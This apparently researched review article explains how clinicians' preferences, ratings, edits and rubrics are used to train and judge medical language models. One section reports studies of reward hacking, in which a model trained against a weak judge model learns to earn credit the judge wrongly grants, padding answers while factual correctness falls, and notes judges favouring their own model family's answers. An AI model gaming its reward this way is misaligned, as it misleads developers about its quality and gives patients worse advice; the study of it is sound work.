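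Choosing between drafts is quicker. Suppose the doctor sees a second draft, "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now", and prefers it. That draft is also shorter and blunter, with no apology and no mention of indigestion, and the preference pair doesn't record which difference led to the choice. A reward model trained on many varied pairs may learn to favor the emergency advice itself, but only if that advice doesn't usually appear with some other feature, such as a blunt tone.

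*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much clinicians' choices between answers reveal about safety. Its data come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), an online platform where clinicians compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and score each answer on several criteria. In about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians scored the two answers equally on harmlessness 42% of the time, and scored the one they chose as more harmful another 4% of the time. Almost half of the choices therefore could not have taught a model which answer was less harmful. This doesn't show that clinicians chose badly, because a tie may mean that both answers were safe.

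Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict the choices from features of the answers. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 when the predictions are no better than a constant guess and 1 when they are perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together reached 0.588, slightly above the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers classify completeness as a surface feature, which is hard to accept in medicine because leaving something out can be dangerous, as in the reply to the man with chest pain. The two groups overlap heavily, since using all the features together raised the figure only to 0.731. Clinicians seem to reward presentation, but these data can't clearly separate its effect from that of safety.

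Rating a reply on separate scales recovers some of the missing reasons. On MOOVE's scale from −2 to +2, a negative score marks a clinically meaningful failure. A doctor might give the chest-pain draft +2 for clarity, +1 for accuracy, −1 for completeness and −2 for harmlessness. The average is zero, which suggests a mediocre answer rather than a dangerous one, so developers need to keep the scores separate. Even then, the −2 applies to the whole reply and doesn't identify "see your doctor this week" as the harmful advice. The extra detail also takes work, since MOOVE's clinicians gave more than 376,000 ratings alongside 26,804 comparisons, or about 14 ratings per comparison.

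Developers could use clinicians' ratings of harmlessness and accuracy to correct preference pairs. Elhassan and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers wherever the clinician had scored the rejected one higher on either measure, although they did this to rank models, not to train one. By their figures, the swap would affect at most about 6% of pairs, and it can't resolve ties.

### Correcting a draft

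To correct the chest-pain reply, the doctor would replace "see your doctor this week if it continues" with "call an ambulance now, because this could be a heart attack" and keep the apology and the list of causes. Unlike the preference pair, this edit shows which advice was wrong and what should replace it.

Yao and colleagues turned edits like this into training data at Abridge, a company whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work. In one example, the patient reported no longer having chest pain, but the draft read "chest pain", and the corrected note read "Denies chest pain."

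Their method, SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training), lines up the draft with the corrected version using an algorithm that biologists developed to compare protein sequences. It sorts the tokens into those the clinician kept, inserted and deleted, with a replaced word counting as one deletion and one insertion. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$, given the conversation and the text before that token. The loss is then

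$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -w_1\sum_{\text{kept}}\log p_t \;-\; w_2\sum_{\text{inserted}}\log p_t \;-\; w_3\sum_{\text{deleted}}\log(1-p_t),$$

where the weights $w$ set how much each group counts. Training raises the probability of kept and inserted text and lowers that of deleted text. (One equation in the paper, as printed, would penalise the inserted words, but the accompanying text gives the rule used here.)

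DPO can also learn from an edit by treating the draft as the rejected answer and the corrected version as the preferred one, but it is poorly suited to small edits. Mishra, Yao and colleagues explain in *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) that DPO tends to reward many words in one text while penalising the same words in the other. The two effects cancel exactly up to the first edit, because the words and their context are identical. After that, words the clinician left unchanged follow different text in each version, so they can receive conflicting signals.

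Yao and colleagues trained on 1,279 corrected passages from seven physicians' notes. They compared the methods on GPT-2, a small language model, using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the corrected note. SALT scored 0.394, supervised fine-tuning on the corrected notes 0.381, and DPO 0.379 at best. The differences are small, and shared words are a poor guide to safety, since "chest pain" shares two of the three words in "denies chest pain". In another test, compared with summaries from supervised fine-tuning, SALT's contained 7% more of the medical concepts that clinicians had inserted, but only 1% fewer of those they had deleted. When the researchers counted words instead of concepts, SALT's summaries contained 5% fewer of the deleted words, but also 7% fewer of the inserted ones.

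Corrections seem to take little effort. They changed about 6% of the tokens, whereas notes written from scratch differed from the drafts in about 46%. The share of changed tokens is only a proxy for effort, because a clinician still has to read the draft closely enough to find the error. If the clinician overlooks one, SALT treats the wrong words as kept text and makes the model more likely to produce them. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether an edit fixed an error or suited a doctor's preference. Changing "heart problem" to "cardiac problem" produces the same kind of signal as adding the ambulance.

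Privacy rules make real edits hard to obtain, so Mishra and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 imitate them. The models either added errors to a good summary or repaired a poor one, which gave a better and a worse version for training. SALT then raised the factuality score of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by about 2%, and DPO raised it by 1.4%. But when a doctor and two medical students checked ten examples, they judged that only 43% of GPT-4's repair instructions made a summary more factual.

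More recent projects use corrections in other ways. *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* (2025) describes an add-on model that corrects another model's medical answers, so developers don't have to retrain the original. In *ClinAlign* (2026), by Lyu, Wang and colleagues, physicians corrected AI-drafted criteria for judging answers across 7,034 examples. In *MentalHospital* (2026), clinicians compare only an AI model's low-confidence evaluations of psychiatric consultations, and DPO then trains the model on their choices.

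Clinicians can also choose among drafts and correct their choice in the same task. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave three internal medicine physicians three drafts of each note. The physicians picked the best and the worst, then made small corrections to the best. The team had already trained a version of Llama 2 to imitate notes by Google's Gemini Pro. They then ran two rounds of DPO on the physicians' feedback, using 147 conversations between doctors and patients. DPO compares whole notes, so the training didn't directly use the locations of the corrections.

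Three other physicians rated notes for 40 further conversations without knowing who or what had written them. In 90.4% of their ratings, the model's notes were at least "acceptable" for readiness, completeness and accuracy. In the diagnosis and plan section, the model's notes averaged 4.2 out of 5 for readiness, compared with 4.1 for physicians' notes, even though the model's overall accuracy was slightly lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate minor inaccuracies in a note that needs less editing. If so, training a model on their choices could make its notes more convenient but somewhat less accurate.

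The experiment can't show how much the physicians' feedback contributed, because the final ratings did not include the model from before the feedback. Two of the three physicians noticed fewer invented facts after the first round. The team stopped after the second round because the work took so much time, but did not publish how long it took.

### Judging the steps

A doctor answering the man with chest pain would list the dangerous causes, ask about warning signs such as sweating or breathlessness, decide how urgent the case is, and give advice that fits the urgency. The draft does the first step, since it mentions a heart problem, but fails at the rest. Judging each step makes it explicit that the model named the danger and then gave advice that didn't reflect it, which the correction only implied.

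In *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of feedback, which researchers call process feedback, to medical chatbots that diagnosed too early or kept asking questions without reaching a diagnosis. They blamed preference data that mixed the styles of doctors who take a full history first and doctors who suggest a likely diagnosis early and then test it. They therefore drew up a single flowchart based on doctors' expertise and turned it into six rules.

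At least three annotators scored extracts from 400 online consultations, giving 0 if the doctor broke a rule, 1 for partial compliance and 2 for full compliance. ChatGPT suggested scores first and the annotators corrected them. The team trained a scoring model on 1,800 of the resulting examples and used it to rank possible replies. A good question may pay off only later in a conversation, so the score for a reply $c$ after the conversation $h$ includes predicted future rounds:

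$$s(c \mid h) = v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d^{\,i}\, v_i.$$

Here $v_0$ measures compliance with the rules right after the reply, $v_i$ measures it $i$ rounds later, and $d$, which is at most 1, can reduce the weight of later rounds. A step earns little credit if the chatbot skipped the one before it, so a confident diagnosis can't make up for missing questions. DPO then trained the chatbot on the higher- and lower-scoring replies.

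Dou and colleagues tested it on 72 cases, with GPT-4 playing the patient and two physicians marking the conversations. Correct diagnoses rose from 39.1% to 56.7%, but only to 42.6% when the team gave all six rules equal weight, so the order of the steps mattered a good deal. The improved chatbot still asked about only 24% of the key symptoms. A flowchart also limits what the model can learn. If the flowchart has no branch for emergencies, a chatbot can follow every step and still tell the man with chest pain to wait. Most of the steps were also scored by the scoring model rather than a physician.

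A model can be trained on written reasoning without anyone judging the individual steps. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) reports using DPO to bring both the reasoning and the final diagnosis closer to experts' preferences, with equal weight on every token. Such a preference pair shows which whole line of reasoning is preferred, but not which step went wrong in the other.

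By October 2026, researchers were applying feedback to entire interviews. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on simulated first appointments, which another AI model graded against clinical criteria. To test the result, 32 psychiatrists played patients and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing whether the original or the trained model had conducted the interview. The trained model scored higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs. It also took a median of 60 turns per interview, against 8 for the original, so some of the gain may come from asking more questions.

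In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model underestimated an acute risk 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%. However, it left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of ordinary simulated interviews. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that filters on a model's output can't catch such omissions, because there is no harmful text to block.

### Two large programmes

CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used MOOVE to gather feedback for a model it could run itself. It recruited 241 clinicians from 22 specialties, who wrote more than 3,700 realistic patient cases and completed over 12,500 evaluations. The hospital used these to retrain and test a 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron, a family of medical language models. It reports significant improvements on 11 criteria, including safety, fairness and clarity, and performance comparable to leading commercial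 systems.

CHUV's announcement doesn't give scores, name the commercial systems or explain how the evaluations became training data. Carra, the first author of the project's paper, lists the paper as under review in the slides *Keeping humans in the loop*. The slides give somewhat lower counts (231 experts, 3,394 vignettes and more than 10,000 evaluations), possibly because they cover an earlier or filtered set. Without the scores, nobody outside the project can tell how much safety improved or whether the most dangerous answers became rarer.

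In the wider MOOVE data, from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries, a related Meditron model built on Llama 3.3 ranked above the ordinary Llama 3.3 in clinicians' preferences. But it received failing marks for harmlessness about twice as often (14.8% of ratings against 6.8%). Elhassan and colleagues warn that different models faced different mixes of questions, so this doesn't prove that Meditron's training made it less safe. Even so, a hospital choosing a model should ask for the failure rate as well as the preference ranking.

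A newer Meditron model, EPFLiGHT's *Apertus-70B-MeditronFO*, learned from example answers through supervised fine-tuning instead of from preferences. It beat an earlier 70-billion-parameter Meditron in 96.6% of comparisons on an automated version of MOOVE. Software chose the winners, so the result is weak evidence of what clinicians would choose.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a programme with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. It covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Depending on their role, the clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of those replies or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations, and outside experts reviewed the guides.

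Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. The reviewers agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

The clinicians' feedback may not explain all of these reductions, because much else had changed between GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5. The published comparisons with the previous GPT-5 rely on OpenAI's own measurements. In one automated test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that met the company's standard rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also estimates that replies falling short of the standard became 65% to 80% less common in real use. The standard comes from the same guides that OpenAI used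 to teach the model, so the automated result mainly shows that the model learned OpenAI's definition of a good reply. The reviewers' smaller reductions are better evidence that clinicians would approve of the model's replies.

OpenAI has not released enough for another hospital or developer to repeat the work. It kept the tests it built with clinicians for internal use. It published only the percentage reductions from the clinicians' reviews, not the underlying rates, so a 52% cut could mean a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%. The company doesn't say whether it used the ideal replies for supervised fine-tuning, whether it trained a reward model on the safety ratings, or how much either contributed.

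A rating of a single reply can also miss a danger that builds up over many messages. In a later update, OpenAI described "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise such danger, so far only for self-harm and harm to others. In internal testing, the company found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats, so feedback from those chats would have given it no reason to add them. In another update, OpenAI announced tests that simulate long mental health conversations.

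## Can doctors write the criteria and let an AI apply them?

A clinician's rating or correction covers only one reply, and a model in training writes thousands more. A rubric can extend the clinician's judgment to more of them. Physicians list what an answer to a question should and shouldn't contain, and a judge model checks every new answer against the list, much as GPT-4o checked MAGIC's skin images against a dermatologist's checklists. Models trained this way score much higher on automated medical tests. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the physicians' work, and one experiment suggests that a model can satisfy more of the criteria while its answers get worse.

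### Turning a checklist into a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The table uses illustrative criteria and weights to score the draft reply that told the man with chest pain to rest and see his doctor that week.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Names the heart as a possible cause | +5 | Yes | +5 |
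| Asks about sweating or breathlessness | +3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| Advises waiting to see a doctor | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the most points possible. With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ equal to 1 if the judge model marks it as met and 0 if not,

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

The draft earns −1 of a possible 20 points, or −5%. The blunter reply, "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now", earns 17 points, or 85%. Without the penalty from the last criterion, the draft would score 35%.

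HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, takes this approach. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with weights from −10 to 10 (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). Researchers often report results on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult cases.

The same score can serve as a reward. According to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), Gunjal and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on weighted criteria improved HealthBench results substantially more than training on ratings from a scale. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, the judge model scores them, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

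$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's score, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Because only differences within the group count, GRPO can't reinforce something that no answer contains. If all eight answers to the man with chest pain omit the ambulance, they all miss the same 10 points, and that criterion has no effect.

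Some teams skip the division or award points for avoiding faults, which leaves every advantage unchanged, but raising negative scores to zero changes the advantages. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a test built from online medical discussions, raises any negative case score to zero. In training, the same rule would score a reply that delays an ambulance no lower than a blank one.

### ClinAlign: physicians edit an AI's criteria

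In ClinAlign, the project in which physicians corrected AI-drafted criteria, Lyu and colleagues first tried a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, which failed. They had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, with access to the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to copy the 9,000 answers. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement. The model had apparently learned what those rubrics rewarded and little that carried over to new questions. One run with a small model doesn't rule out supervised fine-tuning in general.

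For the main project, the team gathered 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two competing answers. Three physicians chose the better answer by majority vote. The team then told GPT-5.1 which answer had won and had it draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. One physician flagged wrong, vague or missing criteria, and a second physician audited the result. If the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

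The 111 physicians spent 632.2 hours on the work. At $24 an hour, that cost $15,172.80, or about five minutes and $2 per example.

The team then trained the original 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using another open model, Qwen3-32B, as the judge. The last two columns of the table come from LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
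|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Written from general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| The same, plus 16,872 questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

Most of the rise from 5.2% to 22.9% on HealthBench-Hard came from the unedited drafts, which had already taken the model to 21.2%. The physicians' edits added 1.7 points there, 4.1 on the full HealthBench and 6.9 on reasoning. Lyu and colleagues also credit the edits with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 3.6 points on safety and ethics. They give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

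GPT-5.1 had the physicians' choices when it wrote the drafts, so the comparison measures only what the editing added, not what an AI model could do without physicians. The choices may have mattered more than the editing, but the team did not train a version without them.

### Did the drafts steer the physicians?

People who edit a draft tend to stay close to it. A physician writing criteria from scratch might put calling an ambulance first, but the same physician might approve a tidy draft list that never mentions it.

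ClinAlign's main safeguard is a second physician who audits the rubrics. A quarter of the rubrics went back at least once, so the physicians weren't just approving whatever they saw. However, the auditor also worked from a rubric that GPT-5.1 had started, and an audit can't remove an influence that both physicians share. The physicians also had little time. If the 632.2 hours include choosing the better answers, physicians read each example at least five times, for about a minute each time. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many criteria the physicians changed. A more direct test would have some physicians write their criteria before seeing a draft, then compare the two sets.

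The drafts also set the form of the rubrics. GPT-5.1 was instructed to write positively worded criteria in a format that had a field for a description but none for a weight. The instructions for the revised version kept that format. If the final rubrics have no weights or penalties, calling an ambulance counts no more than using plain language. In the worked example, the dangerous draft would then meet two of the four positive criteria and score 50%, while the safe reply would score 75%. The safe reply would still score higher, but by 25 points instead of 90.

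### From 7,034 rubrics to 119 principles

Even at $2 per example, physicians can't write a rubric for every question a patient might ask, so Lyu and colleagues looked for recurring criteria. They sorted the rubrics by how urgent the question was, how much uncertainty remained, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 tasks the user wanted done. Software grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, and physicians edited the results into 119 principles. Under one principle, when only an examination or test could settle the matter, the answer should state this limit and avoid a definite diagnosis or dose.

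For a new question, GPT-5.1 chooses the categories, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into specific criteria. The team used this process for 16,872 more questions. At ClinAlign's earlier rate, the same work would have taken physicians about 1,500 hours and cost about $36,000.

On the original 7,034 questions, rubrics written from principles did about as well as those the physicians had edited one by one. Adding the new questions raised the HealthBench-Hard score to 27.2%, and a larger 30-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 15.0% to 33.4%. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of computation, training on more distinct questions worked better than repeating a smaller set.

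This method can fail in a new way because no physician checks the categories or the finished rubrics for the extra questions. If GPT-5.1 files the man's chest pain under routine concerns, it will retrieve the principles for that category, and the rubric may not mention an ambulance. The judge model could then apply the rubric correctly and still reward the wrong advice.

### Reusing physicians' criteria

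*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also generated the rubrics automatically. For each medical conversation, ORBIT finds similar HealthBench cases and criteria, which a language model uses as examples to write a new rubric. The reward is the sum of the points, including penalties.

ORBIT raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HealthBench-Hard from 7.0% to 27.5% with about 2,000 conversations, and to 37.3% with 28,000. By comparison, ClinAlign's small model scored 27.2%. Physicians still contributed to ORBIT's result, because they wrote the HealthBench criteria that it imitates. A development version scored 17.9% when the team generated rubrics using those criteria as examples, and 10.7% without them.

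The examples also give ORBIT an advantage on this test. Wang and colleagues excluded every HealthBench-Hard case from the examples and filtered out close matches, so the model probably didn't learn the answers. But the training criteria still follow the style and priorities of the people who wrote the test. ClinAlign's main training did not use HealthBench rubrics, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the method also works on criteria written by someone else.

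ORBIT's gains were also uneven. Completeness rose from 0.8% to 48.9% and the score for emergency referrals from 9.3% to 51.6%, but communication quality fell from 57.5% to 42.1%. One physician reviewed the generated criteria for 60 cases and considered 90.7% of the criteria clinically meaningful. That is a good rate for an automatic system, but about one in eleven still rewards or penalises something of no clinical value.

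### What the benchmark scores are worth now

Lyu and colleagues point out that their larger model's score of 33.4% beat DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, two leading models of 2025. GPT-5 had since reached 46.2%, according to the table in *InfiMed-ORBIT*. The results were impressive for small models that a hospital could run itself, but no longer close to the best.

By November 2026, the full HealthBench no longer separated models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks, dropped it because the scores of eight models, from a 27-billion-parameter open model to GPT-6 Astra, had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. It kept HealthBench Professional, a newer test of 525 queries from clinicians that adjusts scores for length. Among the ten highest-ranked models, the median score on this test was 69.1 for communicating with patients but 55.5 for clinical decisions, where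 GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 63.6.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on the judge model. When *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge instead of GPT-4.1, the same model's HealthBench-Hard score was 11.6 points higher than OpenAI had reported. Even the starting scores that ClinAlign and ORBIT report for Qwen3-4B-Instruct differ by 1.8 points, slightly more than the gain from physicians' edits in ClinAlign.

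### How far to trust the judge model

The largest of three recent tests suggests that a good judge model agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups totaling 135 physicians marked the same answers against the same criteria, which gave 82,500 matched decisions. The study measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which equals 1 when two sets of marks are identical. The physician groups averaged 0.772 with each other, and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 with the physicians.

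The team also trained a small judge model on physicians' marks, and it reached 0.826. A judge can agree with both groups more than they agree with each other if it learns what they have in common. The training and test answers came from different models, but they seem to concern the same 250 cases, so the judge may do worse on criteria it has never seen.

*LiveMedBench* reports a less encouraging result. Its two physicians had an agreement of 0.89 with each other, while GPT-4.1 reached only 0.76 with them. For whole cases, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, about twice the 0.26 for a judge model that gave an overall mark without a rubric. With two physicians and 292 criteria, this test is weaker evidence than *ClinConsensus*, but it shows that a judge can fall well short of physicians even when the physicians agree with each other.

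The third test, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), compared nine judge models with ten physicians. Its benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 questions from medical students' flashcards. The judges used a reference answer to mark each whole answer as correct or incorrect. The best judge's kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.694, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average kappa between one physician and the other nine was 0.709.

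The averages hid a bias among judges that marked their own answers. Four of the five passed those answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. ClinAlign and ORBIT both used a Qwen model to judge another Qwen model. This bias matters less in GRPO than in a ranking of models, because GRPO compares answers from the same model, and favouritism cancels out if it is equal for every answer.

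The other weakness is that the judges almost never reported that they couldn't tell. The typical physician declined to mark 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges left at most 0.5% of answers unmarked overall, and two of the strongest left none. A training system that relies on such a judge will receive a definite score even where a physician would have asked a specialist.

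### Training can exploit the judge's mistakes

These tests use answers from models that had not been trained against the judge. During training, a model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by training the same 7-billion-parameter model twice on about 12,500 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini judged one run, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged the other. Every 25 steps, three leading AI models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

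The share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The weaker judge's scores rose throughout, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. But on HealthBench, the model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Both judges wrongly gave credit in the same three ways, which were about equally common. A judge might credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, assume something the answer never stated, or accept a vaguer statement than the criterion required. For example, if the chest-pain rubric asked for an explicit warning of a heart attack, a judge might accept "a heart problem".

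An ordinary accuracy test would barely have predicted the difference between the two runs. Measured against medical experts' marks, the weaker judge had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and the stronger one 0.802. A judge can therefore score nearly as well as another on a fixed set of answers and still be much easier to exploit.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which belongs to the same family as ORBIT's training judge and may be an earlier version of it. It wrongly credited 37.1% of medical criteria. The best defense of ORBIT is that it still showed large gains when GPT-4.1, which took no part in the training, graded its final results. ClinAlign chose its judge more carefully, after finding that Qwen3-32B matched GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 decisions. At that rate, the two models would still disagree on one or two criteria in a typical rubric of 13, and GPT-4.1 is itself only a stand-in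 for a physician.

A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. They were nearly three times as long as the original model's answers.

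Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics are weighted. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding a fault carried only 8.6%. Adding a relevant-sounding paragraph can therefore earn points and rarely loses any. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. ORBIT's gain in completeness and loss in communication quality fit this pattern, and ClinAlign's positively worded criteria seem likely to encourage it.

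This evidence is limited because AI models made all the judgments. When judging without a rubric, the models were also told to pay special attention to factual errors, so physicians might have rated the trained model more favorably. Still, the drop in factual correctness is a reason for any team using rubrics to have someone compare the answers without one.

Several remedies exist. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts five points for failing a safety criterion and one for poor formatting. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that any one is harder to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. That likelihood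 stopped improving at about the same point as the checkers' scores, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training.

### A better score and a better outcome for patients

Training with ClinAlign's physician-revised rubrics raised the small model's score on a creative writing test from 13.2% to 55.3%, a bigger gain than on any of the medical tests. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that rubrics strengthen general skills, such as following the user's intent and organising an answer. Those skills are useful, but part of the improvement on HealthBench may therefore come from better-organised answers rather than safer advice.

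Physicians themselves do badly on such tests. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 of the cases and met an average of 34% of the criteria, as marked by other physicians. The 11 AI models met between 40% and 52%, even though GPT-5.1, a stricter marker than the physicians, assessed their answers. These scores don't show that the models are better doctors, because a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria rewards longer answers, even if a patient wouldn't read them to the end, and physicians write briefly. In *WHBench*, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model.

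The best argument for rubrics is that some criteria describe actions that plainly matter. If a model starts telling people with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance, it may save some of their lives. ORBIT's higher score on emergency referrals suggests this kind of improvement. A fair test would also count the people the model sends to hospital needlessly.

Neither ClinAlign nor ORBIT had physicians compare its model's answers from before and after training. At ClinAlign's rate of pay, 500 blind comparisons of five minutes each would cost about $1,000, a fifteenth of what the rubrics cost.

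## How does expert feedback differ from feedback on everyday uses?

Doctors and the public seem to prefer somewhat different medical answers. For ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues used 7,034 pairs of medical answers from general chat datasets, in which members of the public had already marked the answer they preferred. Before the project's physicians edited any rubrics, three of them judged each pair again. Any two physicians agreed with each other about 70% of the time on average, but physicians matched the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time. The size of this gap depends on how the team handled ties.

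### Physicians relabel the public's choices

About one in fifteen of the 103,575 questions in the original datasets was medical. A developer who trains a general chatbot on such data is therefore using lay feedback to shape medical advice, perhaps without noticing. Many of the labels came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers to their own questions, and others came from annotators who judged answers to other people's questions.

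The 70% figure follows from two numbers that Lyu and colleagues report. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the preference pairs, and they split two to one on the other 44.8%. Three physicians can be paired in three ways. When all three agree, every pairing agrees, but in a two-to-one split only one of the three does. Average agreement is therefore

$$0.552 \times 1 + 0.448 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.701.$$

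Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Lyu and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.47, a statistic that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the physicians could choose only the first or the second answer, $P_e$ would be at least 0.5 in the usual version for three raters, just as two coin tosses match half the time. Kappa could then be no higher than (0.701 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.40.

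The reported 0.47 would need a $P_e$ of about 0.44, which would fit if physicians could also call a tie and did so about 7% of the time. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether ties were allowed. If they were, some pairs should have split the physicians three ways, but the paper reports no such splits. Lyu and colleagues may have used a different formula.

Ties in the original labels matter more. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a description of one of the source datasets, lists ties and rejections of both answers as possible outcomes. If users could call a tie and physicians couldn't, every tie would count as a mismatch. Ties in 9% to 14% of the original labels would then explain the whole gap between how often physicians agreed with users and how often they agreed with each other. In *VisionArena* (2024), a study of chatbot conversations about images, users and experts agreed on 72% of comparisons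 when the researchers left out ties, but on only 56% when they included them.

Users and experts also differ in general chat. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), users agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. In *VisionArena*, the experts, who were PhD students, agreed with each other 77% of the time when ties were excluded, five points more than they agreed with users. ClinAlign's gap of six to ten points is not clearly wider than these. The more obvious difference is that physicians agreed with each other less than most of these experts did.

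An overall agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, whether a user and a physician differ over a reply's bluntness or over whether a man with chest pain needs an ambulance. ClinAlign later classified questions by urgency but did not report whether physicians and users differed more on the urgent ones. It also did not train a model on the original labels for comparison, so the benefit of relabelling is unknown.

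### Everyday and medical feedback compared

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, now Arena) is the best-documented example of everyday feedback. A visitor types any question, reads replies from two models and votes for the better one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its main purpose is to rank models, but the votes become training feedback when a developer trains on the published data. The site also covers models that generate images.

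| | General chat | Everyday pictures | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Users, or contractors without medical training | Mostly users | Physicians and other clinicians |
| What they are asked | Which reply is better | Which picture is better | Which reply is better, often with separate questions about accuracy and harm |
| Cost and volume | Free or paid; up to millions of votes | Free or paid; often large | Paid or donated expert time; usually thousands of cases |
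| Is there a right answer? | For facts and code, but not for a poem | Rarely, beyond matching the request | Often, though experts may dispute it |
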